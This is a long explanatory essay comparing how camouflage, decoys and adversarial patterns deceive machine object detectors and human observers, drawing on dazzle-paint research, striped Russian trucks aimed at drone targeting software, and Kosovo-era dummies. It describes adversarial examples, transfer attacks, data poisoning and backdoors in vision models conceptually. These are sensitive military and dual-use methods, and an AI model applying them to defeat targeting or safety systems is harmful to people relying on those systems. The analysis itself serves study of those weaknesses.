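# Deceiving machine perception and deceiving human observers compared

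## How machines and people are deceived, and how to compare their errors

Military deception is the practice of giving an opponent a false picture of where forces are, what they are and what they are about to do. Two of its oldest tools, camouflage and decoys, are visual. Camouflage changes a real object's appearance to make it harder to find or identify, and a decoy is a false object that the enemy is meant to mistake for a real one. For most of their history, both had to fool only people, such as lookouts, pilots and analysts studying photographs. Armed forces now also search images with software. During the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, the United States used one such platform, the Maven Smart System, to help strike more than 1,000 targets. That was ten times what had been possible before the system existed, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer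 from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

Software that misses fewer trucks than trained analysts do in tests may still miss the trucks an enemy wants it to miss, if the enemy has worked out what makes it fail. Writers on autonomous weapons warned early that machines that outperformed people most of the time would still sometimes fail, "in different and perhaps unexpected ways" (Defense One, 2015). Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* extends the point to military AI in general, which may reduce human error while introducing new kinds of mistake. Deciding whether the software or the analysts are better also requires knowing how often each errs when someone is trying to cause the error, and how much money and effort that takes.

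### From pixels to a report

An image reaches a computer as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point, or pixel. A detector is software that finds objects in such sensor data and gives each a class, such as "truck", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Most detectors today are neural networks, which pass the numbers through many layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes on the result. The network then outputs a list of boxes, each with its class and score. Developers fed the network labelled pictures and ran a training procedure that adjusted the weights until the outputs matched the labels, so no programmer had to specify what a truck looks like. The network can therefore come to rely on anything that tended to occur with trucks in those pictures.

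A detector reports an object only when its score passes a threshold, which people choose. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) used a detector to outline vehicles in computer-edited pictures, kept the boxes that scored above 0.35, and then corrected the remaining mistakes by eye. Choosing a threshold means trading misses, which are real targets that the observer does not report, against false alarms, which are reports where there is no real target. In an invented scene, a truck in the open scores 0.90, a shed 0.45 and a truck half under a tree 0.40. A threshold of 0.50 produces one miss and no false alarms. Lowering it to 0.35 removes the miss, but the shed is then reported as a truck. No threshold gets all three right, because the shed scores higher than the partly hidden truck. A deceiver changes the scores rather than the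 threshold, and only has to move a score from one side of the threshold to the other.

A human observer receives the same light but processes it in ways that are harder to specify. People see a broken outline as a whole and group things that share a colour, following what psychologists call Gestalt principles. They also use context, such as a road, a treeline or fresh wheel tracks, and they can notice a shape that blends perfectly into a hedge when it moves. Expectation also affects what they report. An analyst who knows that a convoy is due will report a blurred rectangle that they would have passed over the day before, because the expectation has in effect lowered their threshold for reporting. An enemy who can influence what the analyst expects can therefore raise or lower that threshold.

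### How far their errors overlap

Schwegmann (2022) argued in *Camouflage methods to counter artificial intelligence recognition* that the features that make an object stand out to a person do not carry over to AI systems. If that were strictly true, a deceiver would always need two separate tricks to fool both people and machines. Researchers can test the claim by checking whether people and machines fail on the same pictures.

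Accuracy is no help here, since two observers may each get 75% of a set right and fail on different items. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used a measure they called error consistency. It starts from the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and corrects for the agreement that chance would produce at their accuracies:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

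A κ of 0 means that two observers' errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and a κ of 1 means that they always succeed and fail together. If each observer is right on 75% of the pictures, their chance agreement is 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. If they actually agree on 75% of the pictures, κ is one third.

Geirhos and his colleagues found a figure close to one third (0.331) between people, on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The figure was 0.068 between people and a standard network of the time, and 0.711 between that network and one with a quite different, brain-inspired design. So the networks shared errors with each other far more than people did with one another, and shared hardly any with people.

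That result is six years old, and the gap has since narrowed enough that machine errors can no longer be called unrelated to human ones. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of images chosen to differ from the training data of large vision models, reports values between people and models of 0.15 to 0.45. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on filled silhouettes that ten people had classified in an earlier experiment. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those also matched the consistency that people show with one another. The median for the other thirty was 78% of that consistency.

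A trick that fools a machine won't necessarily fool a person, or vice versa. In the texture and silhouette experiments, researchers altered every picture by the same general method, such as swapping an object's surface or blacking out the inside of its outline. An attacker can instead search for a particular alteration that fools one observer and not the other.

### What a deception can attack

A deceiver can intervene at different points, by changing how an object looks, tampering with the signal a sensor receives, corrupting the examples a model learns from, or exploiting what the observer already expects to find.

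| Point of attack | What the deceiver does | Effect on a detector | Effect on a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Paints or covers a real object, or builds a false one | The score falls below the threshold, or a dummy scores above it | The outline melts into the background, or a dummy passes for real |
| Signal | Sends counterfeit signals that the sensor accepts as real (spoofing) | Correct processing of false data | A plausible but false display |
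| Training data | Corrupts the examples (data poisoning) | Wrong weights before the system enters service | Repeated harmless experience teaches the person to ignore a warning |
| Expectations | Stages a false object or routine where the enemy looks for a real one | Little, unless setting and object went together in training | The person finds what they were looking for |

The rows overlap in practice. An inflatable tank looks like a real one, and its crew also puts it where a real tank would likely be.

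The third row differs from the others in timing. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), divides attacks on models into those made during training and those made after deployment. Someone who poisons training data does so long before the battle, perhaps without knowing where the model will be used, while someone who repaints a truck does it on the spot and can see what they are hiding. A backdoor is a hidden rule, planted by poisoning, that makes a model err when a chosen trigger appears. It requires both corrupted training examples beforehand and the trigger on the day.

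### Inputs that an opponent chooses

An ordinary error rate is an average over a test set, so it depends on how common each kind of picture is in that set. An opponent changes that mix. If a detector fails on one paint scheme in ten thousand, its testers may never come across that scheme and will measure a very low error rate. But an enemy who finds the scheme can paint every truck with it, and the detector will then fail on all of them.

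An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually by optimisation, so that a model gets it wrong. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's inner workings and can calculate which small change to each pixel would move the model's score in the desired direction. Repeating this step many times produces an image that may look unchanged to a person but that the model assigns to another class. The same kind of calculation produces adversarial patches, which are printed patterns placed on or near an object. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, but recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

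An attacker can seldom query an enemy's detector even once, which makes transfer important. A trick transfers when it is built against one observer, machine or human, and also works against another. The attacker trains a substitute model, builds a white-box attack on it and hopes that the result also works on the real target. It often does, apparently because models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between classes.

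A model can be deceived without any calculation if an input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the examples it was trained on. Plain netting can be enough. Stein and her colleagues, most of them at the Dutch defence research institute TNO, trained a detector on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles in 15 classes, then tested it on seven of those classes with and without camouflage. Mean average precision, a score out of 100 that combines finding an object with naming it correctly, fell from 86.6 on bare vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Most of the camouflaged vehicles were photographed close up and remained plainly visible. The detector mainly had trouble telling similar vehicles apart once foliage or netting had broken up their outlines.

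Changing the training pictures recovered part of the loss. Stein and colleagues used an image generator to add foliage, nets and other covers to the pictures, which raised the detector's score on real camouflage to 69.9 without lowering its score on bare vehicles. Even drawing crude black bars across the pictures raised the camouflage score to 62.6. The test used only one detector and 303 camouflaged images from the web, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Still, it shows that a trick can become much less effective once the other side has trained on it.

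### A formula for error under attack

Three quantities are enough for a first comparison. Let e be the ordinary error rate, q the share of inputs that the adversary controls, and a the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts in which a deception produces the error it was meant to produce. The overall error rate is then

E = (1 − q)e + qa

The first term covers the inputs the adversary leaves alone, and the second covers the rest. For misses, q is the share of real targets on which the adversary uses the trick. The same formula works for false alarms if q is the share of harmless objects in view that are decoys and a is the share of decoys that the observer reports as real.

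Here is an invented example. A detector misses 1% of trucks and an analyst misses 5%. The enemy has a pattern that makes the detector miss 60% of the trucks that carry it and leaves the analyst unaffected. With no patterns about, the detector is five times better. Each additional percentage point of trucks with the pattern adds 0.59 points to its miss rate, and it draws level with the analyst at

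q = (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.60 − 0.01) ≈ 0.068

When more than about 7% of trucks carry the pattern, the detector misses more trucks than the analyst. At 50%, the detector misses 30.5% of all trucks, while the analyst still misses 5%. The detector's ordinary error rate has little effect on the threshold, which would rise only to 8.3% if that rate were zero.

Defences change the error rates but don't eliminate the problem. The best-supported one, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, and usually somewhat reduces accuracy on clean inputs. In the formula, it lowers a and raises e. If it halved a to 30% and raised e to 3%, the detector would do better with the defence only when more than about 6% of trucks carried the pattern, so an army's decision to adopt it depends on how often it expects the enemy to use the pattern. Such defences also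 warrant caution because of their record. The NIST taxonomy describes one evaluation that circumvented 13 published defences and another that bypassed 10 methods of detecting adversarial examples.

Neither a nor q is fixed. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), who tested an evasion attack against a vehicle detector, warned that such attacks can be sensitive to the object's type, orientation, position and scale. A pattern that works on 60% of attempts may succeed nearly always from one side and hardly ever from another. In Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI*, Schwegmann, of Germany's Fraunhofer institute IOSB, calls adversarial effects "sometimes quite fragile in the real world". Saab makes camouflage and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the expert it quotes is playing down the newer product. The value of q grows with the reward. In the second half of 2020,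 when unemployment benefits were at stake, the American identity service ID.me counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks.

### Which trick is cheaper

The example assumed a pattern that has no effect on the analyst, but real patterns can raise or lower the analyst's miss rate. Many are garish, and complex, conspicuous patterns can reveal the attack to human observers, which would lower the miss rate. Xie, Ruan and colleagues address this problem in *Unnoticed Yet Effective* with a camouflage meant to defeat both networks and people. Hübner and Schwegmann (2024) pursue the same aim for military use in *Developing dual attribute adversarial camouflage patterns for counter-AI reconnaissance*. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that human raters judged its patterns stealthier than earlier ones. Part of that evidence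 comes from asking people which pattern best matched a reference area. Picking the best match at leisure is much easier than finding a vehicle that nobody has pointed out, so the ratings do not provide a value of *a* for people.

Nets and covers affect both human analysts and machine detectors, but a single cover can have a different effect on the analyst and on each type of detector. In *Impact of color in computer and human-based object recognition under occlusion* (2026), objects in camouflage colours that partly hid a target made recognition harder for people and for most transformers, the newer family of networks. Classical convolutional networks instead tended to do worst when the obstruction was a neutral colour.

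The ranking then depends on price. In an extension of the invented example, the enemy has 100 trucks and 2,000 units of money. A pattern costs 100 and works as before. The analyst misses 40% of the trucks under a net, and the detector misses 25%. The enemy knows which observer is on duty and buys whatever makes that observer miss the most trucks. It therefore buys 20 patterns against the detector, at any net price in the table, and as many nets as it can afford against the analyst.

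| Price of a net | Trucks under nets | Analyst misses | Detector misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 19.0% | 12.8% |
| 100 | 20 | 12.0% | 12.8% |
| 400 | 5 | 6.8% | 12.8% |

The ranking of the two observers reverses when a net costs about 90. Only the price of deceiving the analyst changes between rows; the observers themselves stay the same. An enemy who does not know which observer is watching has to split the money between the two and gets less deception for it.

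Real attackers do seem to use simple methods. The NIST taxonomy describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. An army has a research budget that web criminals lack, but it also has little reason to pay for optimised attacks when covering an object with a tarpaulin is enough.

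### Errors that copies share

So far E has been an average, but two forces with the same average can get very different results. A thousand copies of one model have the same weights, so if they receive the same input and the software has no random element, they will all return the same output, right or wrong. Human analysts differ in training, fatigue and temperament, so among a thousand of them, some will notice what others miss.

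Error consistency, κ, gives a rough estimate of the difference. If two observers have the same miss rate e, the chance that the second misses a truck that the first has missed is e + κ(1 − e). The values of κ used here come from the 2020 experiment, which did not involve trucks, so the results are only illustrative. At a miss rate of 5%, a second analyst would miss about 36% of the trucks the first missed. A second network of a different design would miss about 73% of those the first network missed, and a second copy of the same network would miss all of them. Adding an analyst therefore still helps, even though analysts are far from independent of one another, while adding a copy of the same network does not.

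Copies of the same model often make the same errors even when there is randomness in the software. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) describes a test in which six models that answer questions about images each ran three times on the same 300 pictures of tangled paths. Agreement between runs of one model on which pictures it got right ranged from κ = 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on a picture, they gave the identical wrong answer in 42% to 74% of cases, although many wrong answers were possible. Unlike these runs, copies in the field may receive different images of the same object. Two drones view a truck from different angles, so a pattern that works from only one side will not deceive both, though one that works over a wide range of views will.

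Paul Scharre writes in CNAS's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, in a passage quoted by Gizmodo, that a flaw shared by autonomous weapons of the same type could cause large numbers of them to fail at once. He lists enemy manipulation among the causes.

Economists and computer scientists study the civilian version as "algorithmic monoculture", which Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised in 2021. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises their concern: when many institutions use one model, its errors become perfectly correlated and the benefit of having several decision-makers disappears. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) partly defend the practice in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, concluding that it is less problematic than critics have supposed and that none of the objections is decisive against it in general. Their cases are hiring, lending, medicine and criminal justice, but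 an enemy army, unlike most bank applicants, works together to find an input that every copy of the model gets wrong and can use it against all the copies at once.

Buying from several suppliers, the obvious remedy, may help less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different language models agreed with each other more than with the truth, and that the problem was worse among models from the same company and among larger models. The study tested text models rather than vehicle detectors, but the high κ between dissimilar image networks in 2020 suggests a similar problem. Copies of one model are easier to correct than a group of analysts, because once engineers find a flaw and retrain the model, a single update can repair every copy, whereas each analyst has to learn the new trick separately.

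## Dazzle paint on ships in 1917 and on trucks in 2026

Armed forces have tried dazzle paint, a camouflage of bold, high-contrast shapes, against both people and machines. In 1917 the British began covering ships with it so that German submarine officers would misjudge a ship's course even when they could see the ship clearly through their periscopes. In late May 2026 black and white stripes appeared on Russian army trucks in occupied Ukraine, apparently to defeat the detectors that help Ukrainian drones find vehicles. The patterns look alike, but the stripes have to keep a detector from recognising the truck at all.

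### Aiming at a moving ship

First World War torpedoes were not much faster than large ships. Lovell, Sharman and Meese (2024), in *Dazzle camouflage*, give the G/6D type a speed of 35 knots and a range of 3.5 km. A torpedo fired straight at a moving ship would pass behind it, so the officer had to aim at where the ship would be when the torpedo arrived.

Let α be the angle between the ship's heading and the line from the ship to the submarine. It is 0° for a ship coming straight at the submarine, 90° for one crossing its line of sight (broadside) and 180° for one going directly away. If the ship's speed is v and the torpedo's is u, the two meet when the officer aims ahead of the ship by an angle θ for which

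sin θ = (v / u) sin α

The formula does not depend on distance, so errors in estimating the ship's speed or heading spoiled the aim, but errors in estimating its range did not.

The effect of misjudging a ship's heading depended on its true heading. Lovell and colleagues use the example of a 150 m ship doing 22.5 knots at a distance of 750 m. If the ship is broadside, the correct lead is 40°. An officer who misjudges its heading by 10° changes his aim by less than 1°, and the torpedo still strikes within about 10 m of the middle of the hull. If the ship has turned 30° away from him and he still takes it to be broadside, the torpedo crosses its course about 190 m ahead of its middle, well clear of the bow. If the ship has turned 30° towards him and he makes the same mistake, the torpedo crosses only about 65 m ahead of the middle and still hits the hull. The torpedo takes nearly three times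 as long to reach the ship that is moving away, so the same error carries it much further off.

Many dazzle designers therefore concentrated on disguising a ship's heading. American designers in particular came to favour forced perspective, painting shapes that shrink towards the bow as they would on a surface running away from the viewer. This makes the bow look further away than it is, so the ship seems to have turned away.

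### Blodgett's models and the pull of the horizon

Leo Blodgett was the first to measure the effect, in his 1919 bachelor's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His six observers, one of them a naval lieutenant, looked through a periscope at a painted scale model on a long belt that imitated the sea, and turned a dial to the heading the model seemed to have. He tested 12 designs of his own on four classes of ship, in front of four painted skies. Blodgett reported errors of up to about 60°. Models in plain grey or black produced almost none, so the dazzle paint appeared to cause nearly all of the error.

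In *Blodgett's (1919) “Ship camouflage” 105 years on*, Meese and Strong (2025) rechecked Blodgett's tables and found many mistakes. In 19 of the 288 entries, the recorded error did not match the two headings it came from. In another 20, the observer was wrong by more than 90°, often because he had mistaken the bow for the stern. One entry was missing. Excluding all of these left 248. Blodgett had also miscalculated 18 of his 48 averages. More seriously, he had averaged the sizes of the errors and ignored their directions.

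Direction matters because two separate effects were at work. One is the twist that the designers wanted, which always swings the bow away from the viewer. The other is a tendency to see any distant ship as closer to broadside, parallel with the horizon, than it really is. Meese and Strong call this hysteresis, a term they take from Lovell's study. When a ship is heading partly towards the viewer, both effects push the judgement the same way. When it is heading partly away, they work against each other. If λ is the average error for ships heading towards the viewer and ρ the average for ships heading away, then

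horizon pull = (λ + ρ) / 2  and  twist = (λ − ρ) / 2

In Blodgett's corrected data λ was 31.4° and ρ was 18.0°, which gives a pull of 24.7° and a twist of 6.7°. Leaving out one design that did not seem to use forced perspective in the usual direction raises the twist to 7.2°. (The abstract gives rounder figures, about 7° for twist and 19° to 23° for the pull.) Blodgett averaged the sizes of the errors, which amounts to adding λ and ρ, so the twist cancels out. His average mostly measured the horizon pull, which he was not looking for. The twist still seems to have been real, since all 12 designs turned the bow in the intended direction, which would happen by chance once in 4,096 times.

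The pull towards broadside arises because a distant ship that has turned 30° towards the viewer has almost the same outline as one that has turned 30° away. A viewer who cannot tell them apart makes the smallest error on average by guessing broadside. Someone who knew the ship's true length could tell from its apparent length that it had turned, though not which way. German officers had recognition books for looking up the true length, but participants in modern experiments do not.

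If the horizon pull needs no paint, observers should also have misjudged Blodgett's plain grey and black models, yet he reported near-perfect scores for them. He did not record who had judged them or how many times. Meese and Strong repeated the comparison with photographs of six of his models, some in their original dazzle and some edited to plain grey. Sixteen people judged both kinds. The horizon pull was 19.4° for both dazzle and grey ships, and dazzle made the bow appear to turn away by only 3.1° more than grey did. The 3.1° is a rough figure because the photographs showed different ships at different headings. The equal horizon pull is harder to explain away, and it makes Blodgett's scores for the plain ships very doubtful.

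### Testing sailors on a virtual liner

Lovell and colleagues had already run a better-controlled experiment online. They scanned a model of the liner *Mauretania*, which had served as a troopship in dazzle paint, and showed it on screen as it would look from 750 m. The ship appeared in plain grey or in one of five patterns, at headings all round the compass except those close to end-on. Participants turned a ship icon on a chart until it matched the heading they saw. There were sixteen participants, nine of whom, including Lovell, came from a Facebook group for sailors. Each had 174 trials.

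| Ships judged | Horizon pull | Twist away from the viewer |
|---|---|---|
| Blodgett's models, 11 dazzle designs, after correction | 24.4° | 7.2° |
| Photographs of Blodgett's models, dazzle | 19.4° | 0.47° |
| The same photographs, edited to grey | 19.4° | −2.65° |
| Virtual *Mauretania*, four patterns with perspective effects | 30.6° | 7.0° |
| Virtual *Mauretania*, grey | Larger than with any pattern | 3.6° |

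The liner's wartime pattern gave only about 1° more twist than plain grey. The strongest pattern, at roughly 10°, was a regular grid of circles photographed at a slant to exaggerate the perspective. The researchers had designed it to produce twist, and few if any wartime ships had anything like it.

Participants with more years of sailing showed less horizon pull but no less twist. The researchers did not ask for ages, so the difference may come from age rather than time at sea. Blodgett's two experts did no better than his novices. If the newer result holds, experience reduces the larger error, which has nothing to do with paint, but not the smaller one that the paint causes.

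To find out how these errors would affect a shot, the team simulated attacks on ships from 50 to 300 m long at distances of 500, 750 and 1,000 m. They added a random error to the officer's estimate of speed and ran every combination 100 times. Over all headings, dazzle and grey ships were hit at nearly the same rate. The horizon pull already protected grey ships, and the patterns tended to weaken this effect. The twist also cancelled part of the pull on ships that were moving away, for which a wrong heading spoils the shot most. The simulations suggest that dazzle could sometimes have helped the submarine, although the British Admiralty concluded after an inquiry in 1918 that it "cannot possibly assist the submarine".

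Dazzle looks more effective if the officer was skilled. With a horizon pull of only about 10°, which the researchers thought possible for an experienced captain, a strong twist lowered the hit rate for long, fast ships at the greater distances. At short range it could raise the hit rate for the same ships. A well-designed pattern might therefore have helped a troopship like the *Mauretania*, 241 m long, against a skilled captain a kilometre away, but it would have done little for an ordinary cargo steamer, which was shorter and slower.

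Dazzle could have saved ships in two ways that neither experiment set out to test. It could have made observers' judgements more scattered without pushing them in one direction, or it could have hidden a ship's class and so led observers to misjudge its speed.

### What the loss figures leave open

Wartime losses do not show whether dazzle paint worked. The enemy sank, damaged or captured 1,523 Allied ships in 1916, 3,725 in 1917, when dazzle began, and 1,649 in 1918. But submarine activity roughly tripled between 1916 and 1917, and the Allies introduced escorted convoys in mid-1917. Either change could easily hide an effect of paint.

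The two navies reached opposite conclusions about dazzle paint after the war. The Americans pointed out that the enemy had sunk only 1% of their dazzle-painted ships, but gave no figure for unpainted ones. The British found no clear evidence that the paint had ever confused anyone. By then the Allies had painted more than 4,400 ships, at a cost of £2.5 million. Neither navy had run a fair test under battle conditions, which would have compared similar ships, with and without paint, on the same routes in the same months.

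### Stripes on the supply roads

The first striped truck appeared in pictures from Russian-held territory at the end of May 2026. A few days earlier, the Telegram channel Exilenova+ had reported an order to Russian units to repaint vehicles in colours that would not identify them as military. According to 24 Канал's *Стало ще смішніше*, a Ukrainian news report, the order also required units to add the emblems of civic organisations, post a sky-watcher in every crew, and drive mainly in bad weather and on side roads. Stripes are an odd way to carry out this order, since they do not make an army truck look civilian. By 1 June, *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) had described two patterns on Ural and KamAZ trucks, one of broadly straight bands and the other of leaf-like swirls. Both patterns ran over the wheels and tyres.

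The drivers had good reason to try dazzle paint. Ukrainian strikes about 30 to 180 km behind the front had quadrupled between February and May, according to Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, a Bulgarian summary of a report in *The Telegraph*. Tochnyi, a group that monitors the war from open sources, located 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May alone. The Hornet, a US-made attack drone that navigates and communicates through the Starlink satellite network, caused much of the damage. Its developers trained its targeting software on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. Vesti.bg puts its price at about $4,600, while the broadcaster RFE/RL gives $6,000.

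RFE/RL also describes how the Hornet reportedly attacks. Software may flag an object in the camera picture, a human operator selects it, and the drone then flies itself into the target. One person could supervise several drones this way. Paint affects each of these stages differently. It can matter a great deal while the software is searching, but much less when a person looks at what the software has found.

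In the last stage, the drone only has to stay on an object that somebody has already chosen. A simple tracker does this by comparing each new frame with a stored picture of the target, without having to identify it as a truck. iDNES.cz's *Rusové nasadili na frontě „zebrovozy“. Věří, že kamufláž je ochrání před drony* quotes Russian military bloggers who doubted that black and white stripes against soil and vegetation would confuse such a tracker. Strong contrast could even make a truck easier to follow. If the stripes work, they most likely do so during the search for a target, and Newdick presumes that this was the intention.

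### Why a detector might overlook a striped truck

Trying this trick requires no knowledge of the Hornet's software, unlike optimising a pattern against a known detector. It relies only on the trucks looking different from the software's training data.

Geert De Cubber, who studies autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that the patterns would certainly affect a detector whose training pictures did not include them. For Russian trucks, useful clues would include dark green paint and the letter Z, the invasion's symbol. Stripes cover much of the green and can hide the Z. They also add sharp edges across the cab and cargo bed where the training pictures had none, and make the real edges harder to pick out. The truck's wheels, windscreen and boxy outline still add to its score, and the system still detects the truck if that score stays above the threshold.

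Military developers may deliberately make their own detectors more vulnerable to deceptive paint. De Cubber gave the example of a model trained on military buses, which nobody would want to generalize to school buses. A detector that requires a close match to its training images is less likely to mistake a school bus for a military one, but it is also easier to fool with paint.

Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, thinks the tactic may work better than many people realise, and some experimental evidence supports him. Lovell and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Bekers and two co-authors put dazzle patterns on computer models of ships and tested a recognition algorithm that had been trained only on plain ones. In bright weather its accuracy fell from 72% to 56%. In bad weather the difference between plain and dazzle ships faded. The TNO detector's loss of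 nearly 30 points on vehicles under nets and foliage is a more recent example of the same weakness. In both cases the disguise made correct recognition less frequent but did not prevent it altogether. How much it would reduce the accuracy of a Hornet over a Ukrainian road is unknown.

### Heat, human eyes and retraining

Colour matters far less to a camera that records heat. A running engine glows in infrared whether the bonnet is green or striped, and Newdick notes that infrared sensors may not have the same trouble with the patterns, especially at longer wavelengths. Analysts at Defense Express, a Ukrainian publication quoted by 24 Канал, thought an operator with a thermal camera might not even notice the stripes. This objection is much stronger if the drone's software searches in infrared than if it relies on an ordinary daylight camera, and public descriptions of the Hornet do not make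 clear which it uses. An expert quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, a repost of a France 24 article, added that the result would also depend on whether the paint reduces the heat a truck gives off.

A striped truck is also far more conspicuous to people than a green one, and Humphreys agrees that a person can easily see through the disguise. Newdick concludes that such paint makes sense only where Ukrainians are unlikely to be looking, even through a camera. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, promised on 3 June to hit "these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as", according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He has probably seen more strike footage than any of the outside experts, but he also had every reason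 to tell Russian drivers that their paint was useless, and he offered no numbers.

A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government body that promotes military technology, told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human", although some experts have suggested that the Hornet can find and attack targets by itself. If the spokesman is right, the software cannot attack a striped truck without approval. But a person can only approve or reject targets that the software has found, so a truck that the software misses never comes up for approval.

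Suppose the software flags 40% of striped trucks and the operator approves every one. If the operator relies on alerts alone, the other 60% go undetected. If the operator also watches the video and spots half of the trucks the software misses, 30% go undetected. An operator who watches the video from a single drone throughout may catch nearly all of the missed trucks, while one who supervises six drones and waits for alerts will catch few. The paint could therefore become more useful as each operator takes on more drones, even if Brave1's statement remains true.

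Retraining is the most promising answer, but Humphreys told RFE/RL that engineers would need thousands of images of vehicles in dazzle paint, and that the Russians could then change the pattern and restart the cycle. Pictures of the swirls appeared within days of those of the first stripes. Newdick also wonders how hard it would be to keep up with endless new designs.

Ukraine's engineers do not have to wait for each new pattern to appear. The method that Stein and her colleagues used to add nets and foliage to training pictures could also add hundreds of different stripes, swirls and blotches to the trucks in them. Russian crews also have to repaint their trucks one at a time, while a software update can go to every drone. But painting a truck is cheap enough that the crews may think it worth doing for a few weeks' protection.

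Newdick suggests that a drone could be retrained to target the stripes themselves, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. This could endanger civilians, because the Hornets also search for targets along roads that civilian vehicles share. Marijan, another of the experts France 24 interviewed, warned that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. A retrained detector would miss fewer army trucks but raise more false alarms, some of which could be vans with people in them. The reported order to put civic emblems on army trucks would make the job even harder for the operator, who would have to tell a real emblem from a false one on a small moving picture.

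### Still no count

Between June and early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the stripes against a drone's detector or a count comparing striped trucks with plain ones. The July coverage mostly repeats the theory. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article in *The Economist*, reports that people still fly most combat drones remotely and that any one pattern's advantage will probably be temporary, but it has no measurements. A notice from Humphreys's group, the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), has none either. Brave1 declined to discuss details with RFE/RL, which is understandable, since the Russians could use a published success rate to decide whether to keep painting the stripes.

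Strike videos can't show whether the paint works either. Tochnyi's 130 strikes in May, like the American navy's 1%, have no comparison group. Judging the paint would require knowing how many striped and plain trucks used the same roads, and what share of each the drones hit. Video makes the problem worse because there is footage to post when a drone finds a striped truck, but none when it overlooks one. The public record could therefore consist almost entirely of the stripes' failures even if they worked rather well.

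### Tyres on bombers and Marines under a box

Russian ground crews had tried a similar idea on aircraft around August 2023, when they laid rows of old tyres on the wings of parked bombers, including a Tu-95MS at Engels-2 air base. Newdick's publication, TWZ, guessed at the time that the tyres were meant to confuse cruise missiles and drones that compare the view below with stored images of their targets. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, used the tyres as an example in a talk about AI and data. With tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane. She gave no error rates and did not claim that any missile had missed because of the tyres.

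The tyres on bombers may still be more likely to work than the stripes on trucks. A drone operator may be watching a truck on a road, but a missile that recognises its own target may have nobody watching in its last seconds, so a disguise that would fool no person can still work. However, an attacker has time to photograph a bomber parked at a known base from above, tyres included, and load the new picture into the next missile.

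In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre describes how engineers working for DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent several days training a detector on Marines who walked around in front of it. The engineers then challenged eight Marines to reach the detector without being detected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree.

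This story is second-hand and concerns one early system, and the Marines knew exactly what they had to fool. A detector with more varied training might well have caught the Marines who somersaulted. The box is a harder case because it hid nearly every visible human feature and left only its movement as a clue. A human sentry does not need to have seen a walking box before to find one suspicious, but might easily ignore a box that stayed still.

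## Dummy weapons from Kosovo to Ukraine

Unlike stripes on a truck or a box over a Marine, which are meant to cause a missed detection, a decoy is meant to cause a false alarm, so that the enemy wastes ammunition on it, or at least time that could have gone into finding a real weapon. The 1999 Kosovo war offers good evidence of how decoys work on people, because investigators later compared the pilots' claims with what they found on the ground. Both armies in Ukraine now use dummies too, and some that appeared in November 2026 may be meant to deceive software.

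### What NATO crews could see

NATO aircraft bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999, when its Serbian forces were driving Albanians out of Kosovo. Some strikes targeted tanks, armoured carriers and guns inside the province. The Serbs dispersed these, parked them between buildings and put out dummies. The Los Angeles Times (1999) described fake tanks of wood draped with plastic sheeting, and Fisk (1999), in *Liberation Of Kosovo*, reported fake guns and painted roads. According to Cole (1999), in *Intelligence*, a short note on a military news site, the Serbs rolled out 20-foot-wide strips of black plastic, spray-painted with tanks, that looked like roads from three miles up.

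Most crews flew above 10,000 feet (about 3 km) to stay out of reach of guns and shoulder-launched missiles. Phil Haun flew 28 combat missions over Kosovo in an A-10, a jet designed to attack ground forces. In *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019), he recalls searching by eye and with commercial 20-power binoculars. At best, such binoculars make a tank 3 km away look as it would to the naked eye at 150 m, but he was using them from a moving jet. His aircraft had neither satellite navigation nor the camera pods that A-10s carried a few years later. At night, the sensors on other aircraft could not identify targets at all.

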